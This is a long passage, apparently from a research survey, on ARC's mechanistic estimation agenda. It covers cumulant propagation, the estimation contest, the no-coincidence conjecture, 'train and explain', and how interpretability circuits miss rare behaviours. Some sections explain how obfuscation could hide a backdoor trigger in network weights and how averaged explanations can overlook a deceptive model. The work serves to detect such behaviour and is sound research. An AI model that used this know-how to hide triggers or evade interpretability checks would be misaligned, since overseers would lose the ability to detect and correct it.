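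These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for hardware. That is reasonable for a research prototype, but it means the advantage is not yet practical.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates for training. A cumulant-based estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so one can adjust the weights to reduce an estimated error without ever running the network. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. A possible reason is that the student's weights stop being random as soon as training starts. (The paper's other experiment, on rare outputs, comes up again below.)

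### Why random weights make truncation safe

Dropping the high-order cumulants is reasonable only if they are small. In a wide random network they are small for two reasons, which a rough calculation separates.

The output of a single ReLU neuron with a Gaussian pre-activation is far from Gaussian. Half of its values are exactly zero, and its skewness (the third-order cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation) is about 1.64. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds up 256 independent outputs of this kind. If all the weights are equal and positive, the skewness of the sum is $1.64/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.1$. This reduction follows from the central limit theorem and depends only on width. If the weights have random signs, the positive and negative contributions to the third-order cumulant also mostly cancel, and the typical skewness falls to about $1.64/256 \approx 0.006$.

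The second effect depends on the signs being random. Sixteen-fold cancellation is typical for random signs but not guaranteed, and a process that selects weights for some purpose could easily undo it. Such a process could also build relationships that appear only at the third order, like $Z = XY$ above, or only at the tenth. Random weights almost never produce a strong relationship of this kind.

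In an annealed average, over random weights, the third-order cumulants of the pre-activations vanish, because flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights gives equally likely weights and reverses the sign of the cumulant. In any one network they are small but not zero. 504aldo, a contestant in the competition described below, found in *Everything we tried* that setting the skewness to zero in just the final layer of a 16-layer network made the error ten times worse. So a theory that averages over networks can discard information that an estimator for a single network needs.

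### Deep, narrow and recurrent networks

Depth is the main weakness of cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error at order $K$, divided by the variance of a single output, is at most $c_K (L/n)^K$, where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. If the error grows that fast, going from 8 hidden layers to 32 multiplies it by 64 at the third order and by 256 at the fourth. At higher orders, the error falls faster as width increases but also grows faster with depth. The constants $c_K$ may grow with $K$ too, in which case adding orders at a fixed width would eventually stop helping.

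To find better methods, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest with a prize pool that has since grown to over $150,000. Contestants submit an algorithm that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must estimate its average output within a fixed amount of computation. They may use sampling, though ARC said at the launch that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

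The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced a move to 32 layers from June 2026, with a budget equal to about 65,000 ordinary forward passes. Sampling did better in Phase 1, where the best methods tended to be variations of it, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

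jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, went through the contestants' write-ups with help from a language model. Several strong entries ran the network on a carefully constructed set of 66,048 input directions, spaced so evenly that they represent the whole sphere better than random directions do. These are close relatives of the fixed list of test inputs that the word "mechanistic" is supposed to exclude. One team measured how the error of cumulant propagation grew with depth and found powers of about 2.7 at the third order and 4.1 at the fourth, not far from the conjectured 3 and 4. By compressing the fourth-order information instead of tracking all of it, the same team cut the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with the third-order method. Even so, the evenly spaced inputs were about eight times more accurate. The census is a secondary source and the contestants' measurements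 are their own, but the overall picture agrees with what AIcrowd reported.

For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower (1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep), explicitly to give cumulant methods a better chance. This seems to have worked. On the public leaderboard, 504aldo's entry had a mean squared error of $3.9\times10^{-6}$ when it tracked only means and covariances. Adding third-order cumulants reduced the error to $4.5\times10^{-8}$, and adding an approximation to part of the fourth order that took little compute halved it. After allowing for computation, 504aldo estimates the advantage over sampling at a factor of about 200. Submissions remain open until 17 October 2026, and several entrants who ranked higher had not disclosed their methods.

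It is unclear whether that low-compute approximation should count as mechanistic. It uses one coefficient per layer, and 504aldo fitted these coefficients on eight of the contest's public networks. The estimator therefore relies on new networks resembling those eight, though not on untested inputs resembling tested ones. This is safe for random weights from a known distribution, but would be much less safe for a network from anywhere else.

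So results at large width don't settle the question even for random networks. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width. The question is also open for narrow networks. Sampling gets steadily more accurate with more runs at any width, but the error of cumulant propagation at a fixed order has a lower limit that falls only as the network gets wider. Even for half-spaces, ARC has general solutions only for the case where all directions are equally likely and for a restricted family of other Gaussian distributions.

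Recurrent networks may be even harder. In an ordinary random network, each layer's weights are independent of everything that happened in earlier layers, and this independence makes the errors cancel. A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix at every step, so it can amplify the same pattern repeatedly. ARC thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in a random recurrent network than in an ordinary random network. With suitable weights, a recurrent network can carry out any computation, and ARC suspects that an estimator for random recurrent networks would be major progress towards the full matching sampling principle.

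## Trained and adversarially chosen networks

A guarantee averaged over random weights weakens only slightly under mild selection. Suppose a developer draws ten random networks and keeps one, by whatever rule. The estimator's squared error on that network is at most the sum of its squared errors on all ten, so on average it is at most ten times the figure for a single random network. This is Levin's domination condition with a factor of ten. Gradient descent, the usual training method, selects far more strongly, changing the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on training data. If random networks answer yes/no questions like coin flips, finding one that gets 1,000 of them right would take about $2^{1000}$ draws, and a guarantee weakened by that factor is worthless.

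### A second layer that defeats truncation

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show the failure. It has $n_0$ independent Gaussian inputs and $n_1$ hidden neurons, where neuron $i$ has random incoming weights $w_i$. The output neuron applies its activation function to the weighted sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} v_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

If the second-layer weights $v_i$ are random too and the hidden layer is wide, $f(x)$ is close to Gaussian and cumulant propagation works well. An adversary who sees the first layer can instead make each $v_i$ proportional to the product of that neuron's first three incoming weights. With an activation function such as tanh, each hidden neuron's output contains a small multiple of $x_1x_2x_3$, and the sign of the coefficient depends on the same product. Multiplying by $v_i$ gives all these terms the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling. If there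 are many inputs and the hidden layer is much wider than the cube of their number, $f(x)$ is close to $x_1x_2x_3$ after rescaling.

This product has mean 0, variance 1 and a third-order cumulant of 0, like a standard Gaussian, but its fourth-order cumulant is 24 and its sixth is 3,000. If the output neuron is a ReLU, the true average output is about 0.25. Expanding the ReLU in Hermite polynomials, as before, gives 0.40 from the variance alone. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0, and adding the sixth raises it to 4.99. None of these truncations is accurate, and each added cumulant makes the estimate worse.

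The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work in this setting, because for a badly chosen $v$ the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. It poses two problems. In the first, an estimator with suitable advice has to match sampling for every $v$, on average over random first layers. In the second, gradient descent trains $v$ to imitate an arbitrary target function, and a linear-time algorithm has to produce the advice from a full record of the training run.

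ARC's partial solution starts from the fact that a high-degree polynomial in the inputs can approximate $f$ well. In the Hermite basis, the coefficients of degree $d$ form a $d$-dimensional table (a tensor) with $n_0$ entries along each side. Each cumulant of $f(x)$ is an infinite sum of terms, and each term multiplies several of these tables and sums over the indices they share. The estimator needs the tables and a way to approximate the infinite sum.

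It gets the tables as advice. They fit as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the number of samples to match, is below $n_1$. For example, with 100 inputs, the degree-3 table has a million entries, so it needs about a million hidden neurons. Strictly speaking, the tables break the rules of ARC's first problem, because they depend on both layers and advice may not depend on the context, which is the random first layer. The solution fits the second problem better, and ARC believes that an algorithm could learn the tables alongside gradient descent.

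How to estimate the sum is still unsolved. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can approximate the sum in the time available. Otherwise the estimator has to recognise negligible terms early, and ARC had only partial results on this when it described the work in 2025. ARC also warned that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice. The work covers only networks with one hidden layer, in which only the second set of weights is trained.

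### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

In the example, one sentence about $v$ is enough to correct the estimate. ARC believes that something similar is true of every surprising network. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar informal principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, there should be some explanation, even if it falls short of a proof.

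Eric Neyman turned the principle into a precise conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates can all be run backwards. Take a reversible circuit $C$ with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits, and say that it has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verification algorithm $V$, which receives $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

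1. For every $C$ with property $P$, there is a $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ with $V(C,\pi)=1$.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, no such $\pi$ exists.

There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If $C$ behaved like a random permutation, each of them would have a chance of $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The chance that none does is

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n},$$

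or about $10^{-445}$ for $n=10$. A circuit that flips every bit does have the property, but the reason is obvious.

The conjecture applies a worst-case standard to acceptance and an average-case standard to rejection. Given the right advice, $V$ must accept every circuit with property $P$, even one that an adversary built. But $V$ may wrongly accept some circuits without $P$, as long as they make up less than about 1% of random circuits.

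Without this tolerance, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Any ordinary circuit $D$ with $n$ input bits can be used to build a reversible circuit that maps $(x,y,z)$ to itself if $D(x)=1$ and flips every bit of $z$ if $D(x)=0$. An input with $z=0$ keeps its final zeros exactly when $D(x)=1$, so the new circuit has property $P$ exactly when $D$ never outputs 1. A verifier that made no mistakes could therefore check short proofs that $D$ never outputs 1.

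ARC gives an example in which the verifier has to make mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. It has property $P$ with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. Circuits that have $P$ may have no further reason for it, so the verifier should accept them once the advice points out that the first $n$ bits don't change. The same advice applies to the other 63%, so the verifier also accepts those, although they lack $P$. Such advice is a heuristic argument, not a proof. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

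Some coincidences happen by luck, and the principle has to allow for them. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, uses the length of a coincidence's description to tell which ones need a reason. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true for no reason. Hilton applies the principle only when such coincidences occur much more often than that.

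The computational no-coincidence conjecture is still open. *refuting NCP* informally attempts counterexamples to early versions, but includes a note that its examples don't count. A full refutation would be very hard to find because the conjecture is true if NP = coNP, so refuting it would prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* makes this point, although its author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

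The same post shows that settling for 99% may give up less than it seems to. Deciding whether $V$ wrongly accepts a circuit is a problem in NP, so a reduction can turn any circuit $C$ into a second circuit that has property $P$ exactly when $C$ is *not* one of these mistakes. A stricter verifier requires advice about both circuits. If this catches at least a tenth of the mistakes, and each repetition catches at least a tenth of those that remain, then 88 rounds reduce an error rate of 1% to one in a million. However, each round can raise the bound on the running time to a fixed power, so the running time may grow very quickly. The result also depends on each round catching a fixed share of the mistakes, which nobody has shown must happen.

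### Random neural networks in place of circuits

A similar conjecture for neural networks requires random networks that behave like random functions, and many do not. In a very wide random ReLU network, if the pre-activations for two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 at one layer, the correlation rises to 0.61 at the next layer and 0.68 at the one after. It tends to 1 with depth, so a deep network of this kind gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same size.

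Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when this happens. Scale the weights so that every pre-activation has variance 1, and let $a_k$ be the coefficients of the activation function $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials. One layer then changes a correlation of $\rho$ to

$$\frac{\sum_k a_k^2\,k!\,\rho^k}{\sum_k a_k^2\,k!}.$$

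A correlation of 0 stays at 0 only if $a_0 = 0$, which means that $\sigma$ averages to zero on a standard Gaussian. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, for nonlinear $\sigma$, correlations between different inputs shrink exponentially with depth exactly when this condition holds, unless one input is a multiple of the other. Tanh meets the condition but ReLU does not. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from ReLU makes it meet the condition, and a correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two.

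The proof uses an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width. Even with this approximation, it shows only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas for random reversible circuits the dependence is exponentially small.

The conjecture is about a random network $C:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^n$ with width $n$, depth proportional to $\log n$, Gaussian weights and tanh activations. $P(C)$ is the property that no input in $\{-1,1\}^n$ gives an output whose $n$ entries are all negative. As with circuits, a polynomial-time verifier must accept every network that has the property, given suitable advice of polynomial length. For 99% of random networks, it must reject whatever advice it is given.

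This wording seems to need repair. There are $2^n$ inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability $2^{-n}$. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no input that gives an all-negative output, so a verifier that accepts all of these networks cannot reject 99% of random networks. Defining the property by the signs of only half the output entries would fix this, because its probability would then be about $e^{-2^{n/2}}$.

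Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. If it is, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, whereas if it is false, they expect inscrutable circuits to be common, including inside AI models. ARC says that a refutation of its own version might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction.

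### What finished weights can hide

Both conjectures concern whether advice exists, but an explanation can exist and still be impossible to find. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that rewrites a circuit without changing the function it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. Most cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist.

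An obfuscator can hide a trigger, an input on which a model departs from its usual behaviour. Let $G$ be a pseudorandom generator that stretches 100 random bits into 200. Circuit $A$ always outputs 0. Circuit $B$ contains a 200-bit string $y$ and outputs 1 only on inputs $x$ with $G(x)=y$. Idle gates in $A$ make the two circuits the same size.

If $y$ is a random string, almost certainly no $x$ satisfies $G(x)=y$, because $G$ can produce at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ strings. The two circuits then compute the same function, so no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. If instead $y=G(s)$ for a secret $s$, then $B$ outputs 1 on $s$. No efficient algorithm can distinguish $G(s)$ from a random string, so none can distinguish this obfuscated $B$ from the one with a random $y$. So no efficient algorithm can tell an obfuscated circuit with a trigger from one that always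 outputs 0.

The trigger has a short explanation, the 100 bits of $s$, which anyone who watched the construction could have written down. Since a neural network can imitate any circuit, finished weights can hide structure in the same way. An obfuscator might also hide why a network's average output is 0.49 instead of 0.5. Sampling would still reveal the 0.49, but an estimator that only has the weights might be unable to derive it. There is no obvious reason why gradient descent would produce obfuscated weights by itself, but someone who wanted to hide a trigger could obfuscate them.

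### Explanations built during training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to get around obfuscation by recording structure as training creates it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls this kind of monitoring necessary for any probe that has to withstand an adversary.

The Alignment Research Center has stated the idea as a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. A training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$ into weights $T(s)$, and an explaining algorithm $E$ turns the same seed into advice $E(s)$. For every architecture there should be a mechanistic estimator, and for every $T$ an $E$ that takes at most a constant factor longer than $T$. The estimator has the same time limit as before. Let $g_s(c)$ be its estimate in context $c$ for the network trained from seed $s$, and let $\mu_s(c)$ and $v_s(c)$ be the true mean and variance of that network's output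 over $x$. The condition on the error, for every $\varepsilon$, now averages over seeds as well as contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,c}\big[(g_s(c)-\mu_s(c))^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{s,c}\big[v_s(c)\big].$$

$E$ receives the seed, so it can replay the whole training run. If $E$ runs for as long as $T$, training and explaining a network takes twice as long as training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. If both algorithms have unlimited time, $T$ can search for the worst possible weights and $E$ for the most helpful advice, and the statement reduces to the version that covers every setting of the weights.

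The estimator doesn't check the advice. Suppose $T$ tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. $E$ can detect this and indicate in the advice that the network is an unlucky draw, but it has no short proof of this, so the estimator has to rely on the advice. ARC accepts this because the error bound holds on average over seeds whether or not anyone can verify the advice.

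Requiring advice that the estimator can verify would greatly increase the computation it needs. Suppose every setting of a million bits of weights gives an independent random function. The most extreme of these $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ functions has an average output nearly 1,200 standard deviations from the expected value. The squared error of the default guess is then over a million times its usual size, and the estimator needs about a million times as much computation to compensate. In general, the extra factor is the length of the weights in bits, and ARC doubts that so much extra computation would be feasible.

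So far "train and explain" is a conjecture. The theorems about random weights are a special case in which $T$ returns random weights and $E$ does nothing, and the two-layer problem is ARC's first serious attempt at a case with real training. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't help with a network whose maker keeps the training run secret. If a company trains new models on top of an old base model, an explaining algorithm that starts late will also have missed most of the structure, and ARC might have to ask the company to retrain from scratch.

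### Treating a structured network as a typical one

ARC's best guess is that the advice should be some form of compression. In principle, any rare failure makes a network compressible. Suppose an estimator fails on one in a million settings of the weights. Someone could list all the failures in order and identify a failing network by its position on the list, which takes about 20 bits fewer than writing out the weights. But recovering the weights from that position would require testing the estimator on an astronomical number of networks. The short description of the worst instance in Li and Vitanyi's theorem has the same drawback.

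The Alignment Research Center therefore considers only efficient compression, where a significantly shorter program rebuilds the weights $\theta$ in time proportional to the length of $\theta$ and then runs the network. It plans first to find an estimator that needs no advice and works on every network that is *not* efficiently compressible. For any other network, the plan is to take the shorter program as advice, check that it rebuilds $\theta$, and run the estimator on that program. The estimate should be accurate if the program can't be efficiently compressed any further.

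Compressing a structured network would make it an ordinary instance for an average-case estimator. This would work if an estimator that is accurate on most random parameters is also accurate on all incompressible ones, but that is only a hope. An unlucky network found by a long search seems to be an exception, because its short description may take far too long to unpack. ARC is also unsure whether an algorithm could find the compressed version during training.

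A related idea is to describe only the structure and treat the rest as random. The sophistication of a string is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is typical, meaning that the bits needed to pick it out of the set look random. A random string has almost no sophistication, because it is typical of the set of all strings of its length, which a very short program can specify. A trained network might likewise be typical of a much narrower set than all networks of its size.

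*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine its weights, so a very short program can reproduce them, but only by repeating the training. Progressively longer programs could reproduce them faster, and the advice might consist of the whole series of programs.

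One could also split the weights themselves, writing a weight matrix as $W = A + R$, where the advice describes the structured part $A$ and the estimator treats the remainder $R$ as random. Gross and colleagues split the matrices of their toy transformer in a similar way. Their proofs had to allow for the worst-case remainder, but an average-case estimator could assume that most of the remainder cancels.

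No theorem guarantees that the remainder of a trained network behaves like a random draw. In the two-layer example above, $v$ on its own looks like independent noise and is uncorrelated with each weight in the first layer. Anyone who examined one layer at a time would put both layers into the random part, and the estimate would be as wrong as before. ARC's evidence for the approach is thin. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure on toy examples would be a huge red flag.

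### Whether anyone can find the explanations

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt its agenda. He gives the ambitious version of that agenda roughly no chance of success, while he says his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%.

Matolcsi mainly worries about facts that a network simply learns from data. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", but nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it may also take as given that the model behaves well whenever it is prompted to, it will miss a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi knows of no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

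A search for explanations also has to be directed at the right questions. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that is rewarded for deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches anything related to deception. The search could then require far more compute than training the model did.

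A defender of ARC's plan can answer that gradient descent also has to memorise some facts and derive others, and does so without anyone specifying which. A well-chosen score for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi replies that gradient descent only has to predict well. The search for explanations would have to uncover scheming even where this doesn't improve prediction, while ignoring all the other facts that don't improve it.

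He also doubts that every mathematical coincidence has a simple reason. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of four there is a square table of that size, filled with $+1$ and $-1$, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but he and his colleagues looked for a simple heuristic argument for it and found none.

In his reply, Hilton agrees that explaining everything about a network is a daunting goal. He thinks the best case for the research is an intermediate aim, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people can convincingly apply to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something. He first hoped to postpone the question of facts learned from data, but after more discussion he accepted that no realistic safety application can avoid it, because every model of interest learns from real data. He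 still expects the question to become more concrete once there is a working notion of explanation, and he now favours some work on both in parallel. This order of work is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Matolcsi's objection.

*A Mike's-Eye View* partly answers this by letting an estimator learn from samples what users tend to ask, as long as it analyses the model itself mechanistically. The reason is that training may have shaped the model's weights to fool people, whereas nature has not been optimised in that way. This answer covers the distribution of inputs, but it doesn't settle where to draw the line for associations stored in the weights, such as the link from "Barack" to "Obama".

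Networks trained on purely mathematical tasks avoid this difficulty, because there are no outside facts to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of such networks, with between 8 and 1,408 trained parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC made a substantial effort to understand one with 432 parameters, but failed.

One of the tasks is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) proposed a practical test of understanding for these networks, which is to estimate a network's average error without sampling, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. He reported that even this can be surprisingly difficult.

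These results are strong evidence against current methods, since the networks are tiny and nobody designed them to be confusing. They are weaker evidence that explanations don't exist, because few researchers have tried to reach this kind of full understanding. Earlier attempts studied networks that check whether brackets match or do modular addition. *AlgZoo* takes the view that fully understanding a network with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

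## What an explanation accurate on most inputs can leave out

The guarantees for random networks average over networks. Now fix one network, and suppose we have an explanation that predicts its output on each input $x$ with an error $e(x)$ between 0 and 1. If the mean error over inputs is $\delta$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr_x[e(x) > t] \le \frac{\delta}{t}.$$

If an explanation has a mean error of 0.001, at most 1% of inputs can have an error above 0.1. Those inputs could be scattered at random, or they could be all the inputs that mention a particular company.

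Suppose a mechanism in the network is active on one input in a million. An explanation that ignores it is wrong by at most 1 on each of those inputs, so the omission adds at most 0.000001 to the mean error. A search that trades accuracy against length will drop the mechanism unless describing it adds almost no length.

### Short explanations for most inputs

Settling for most inputs does make explanations easier to find. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, study a classifier $f$ that reads $d$ features, each $+1$ or $-1$, and answers $+1$ or $-1$. They explain its answer on $x$ by a certificate, a set $C$ of features that nearly settles the answer. A certificate has error $\varepsilon$ if

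$$\Pr_{y}\big[f(y)\neq f(x)\;\big|\;y_C = x_C\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is a uniformly random input and $y_C = x_C$ means that $y$ agrees with $x$ on the features in $C$. If a spam filter rejects 99% of the messages that contain two particular words, whatever else they contain, those two words are a certificate with error 0.01.

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest certificate for every input, or even approximate its size to within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$, for any $\alpha > 0$. Blanc and colleagues set a weaker goal. For a fraction $1-\eta$ of uniformly random inputs, their algorithm finds a certificate with error $\varepsilon$ whose size is polynomial in $\mathcal{C}(f)$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\eta$, where $\mathcal{C}(f)$ is the average, over inputs, of the size of the smallest certificate with no error. The running time is polynomial in the same quantities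 and $d$. The algorithm may therefore fail on some inputs, and its certificates only have to be short compared with the average, which may be far above the minimum for a particular input.

The algorithm imitates $f$ with a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. The features tested along an input's path serve as its certificate. A tree that tests up to 50 features per input can have $2^{50}$ leaves, too many to build, so the algorithm computes only the path it needs for a given input. Blanc and colleagues call this implicit learning.

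The algorithm fixes one feature at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the noise sensitivity of $f$, which is the chance that the answer changes when each feature is redrawn at random with some small probability. Take $f(x)=x_1x_2$, where each feature is $\pm1$ with equal probability and there are many irrelevant features. Fixing $x_1$ alone leaves the answer at 50/50, so an older method that picks the feature that most improves precision can't distinguish $x_1$ from an irrelevant feature. If each feature is redrawn with probability 0.2, each feature flips with probability 0.1, and the product changes with probability $2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$. Fixing $x_1$ lowers this noise sensitivity to 0.10, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it at 0.18.

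By Markov's inequality, an accurate tree gives accurate certificates for most inputs. Suppose the tree disagrees with $f$ on 0.5% of inputs. Then at most 5% of inputs reach leaves where the disagreement exceeds 10%. For the rest, the path is a certificate with error at most 10%, unless the tree is wrong about the input itself, which happens for at most 0.5% of inputs. The algorithm also tests each certificate on random inputs that share its features and returns nothing if the test fails, so it behaves much like an errorless heuristic.

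The theorem has limited practical use. With $\mathcal{C}(f)=2$ and $\varepsilon=\eta=0.1$, the formulas in the proof allow a tree of depth $10^{58}$, ignoring constants, so the guarantee is no better than listing every feature. The proof also assumes uniformly random binary features, which rules out ordinary images and text. The bound on a certificate's size matters in theory because it doesn't grow with $d$.

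The reduction in explanation size is clearer in a smaller experiment from *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023), which used simple networks that tell two handwritten digits apart. Explanations that made the answer certain needed 19 to 30 features on average, while those with 99% precision needed only 9 to 13. However, finding the 99% explanations took between 28 seconds and nearly six minutes, compared with about half a second for the certain ones. This is presumably because checking for certainty only requires showing that no counterexample exists, whereas checking for 99% precision requires some form of counting.

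Short certificates can also leave out a trigger. Suppose a classifier answers $+1$ unless 20 particular features all equal $+1$, which happens on about one input in a million. For every other input, the empty set is a certificate with error below 0.000001, so the shortest explanation is that none of the input's features matter.

### Average and worst-case faithfulness of circuits

In research on language models, a "circuit" is a set of a network's components or connections that researchers believe performs a particular task. To test a circuit, they run the network but replace the values outside the circuit with averages (mean ablation) or with values from another prompt (resample ablation). If the circuit is a good explanation, the output should hardly change.

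Researchers usually score an explanation's faithfulness as an average over prompts. *The Validation Gap* (2025), for example, accepts a circuit if, on average, it preserves between 99% and 101% of the model's preference for the right answer. A circuit that preserved 50% on half the prompts and 150% on the other half would pass.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst prompts instead, for three circuits that others had published in 2022 and 2023. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads that two people went somewhere and that one of them gave an object to someone, and it has to name the other person. In the greater-than task, it has to complete a date range with a later year. In the docstring task, it has to name the next parameter in the description of a Python function. The first two tasks used GPT-2 small, a language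 model from 2019, and the third used a four-layer model.

They measured the gap between the full model $M$ and the circuit $C$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C)=\sum_w M(w)\ln\frac{M(w)}{C(w)},$$

where $M(w)$ and $C(w)$ are the probabilities they give to $w$ as the next word. If the model is certain of a word, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of 55%. A divergence of 8.83 means a probability of about one in 7,000.

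The results below are for a million pairs of prompts per task. Each pair contains a prompt to complete and a patch prompt. The patch prompt supplies the replacement values and is matched to the first prompt as in the original research.

| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

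By Markov's inequality, at most 10% of the IOI pairs could exceed ten times the mean. Fewer than 0.01% did, but the worst pair reached 15 times the mean. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any patch prompt, the IOI mean rose to 5.15 and the worst case to 14.64.

On the worst IOI prompts, which look ordinary, the model names the right person while the circuit confidently repeats the name of the giver. The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, which led uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso to suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But the dataset has only eight objects, and a basketball also appears in several of the worst cases.

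The test itself partly causes some of the failures. With unrestricted patching, seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same patch prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word wasn't in the prompt it had to complete. The greater-than circuit did best, and its worst cases were mostly predictable. For example, few end years in the century are valid after 1694, but nearly all are valid after 1601, the year in the patch prompt.

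Sampling can bound a percentile but not the maximum. By one calculation, 1,049 independent samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile from above with 95% confidence, if the reported value is slightly higher than the 99th percentile of the samples. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples. Neither bound rules out a disastrous failure on one input in a million.

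### Proofs over regions of inputs

The verification tools described earlier can also check circuits. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a circuit and the full network into one larger network that feeds both the same input. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every input in a small neighbourhood of given images. Their algorithm removes components one at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

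They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs instead of proofs. Of the circuits found by sampling, only 9.5% to 46.5%, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood. All the proved circuits did, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16 on a dataset of small photographs. But finding a proved circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, even on these small vision networks. The guarantee also applies only within each neighbourhood, so it doesn't cover a trigger that looks unlike all the given images.

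*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that the circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. This helps rule out circuits that depend on which examples happened to be sampled, but a search that reliably overlooks a rare mechanism would still meet the guarantee.

### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

More recent circuits for language models still have trouble with rare cases. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits reproduce a model's errors. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always picked the right name would match GPT-2 small on 99.1% of prompts but would reproduce none of its errors.

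Under mean ablation, the published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Its average faithfulness is still 0.956 out of 1. The best of three automated methods for finding circuits reproduced 41.7% of the model's errors, with a circuit of about 6,500 connections.

The automated methods were all meant to match the model's full output, including its mistakes, but they averaged over prompts. One of them, ACDC, removes a connection if doing so raises the mean divergence by less than a threshold, which was 0.003 for IOI. ACDC can therefore remove a connection that matters on only one prompt in 5,000, even if the divergence on that prompt rises by 14.6, about as much as the worst case in the 2024 study.

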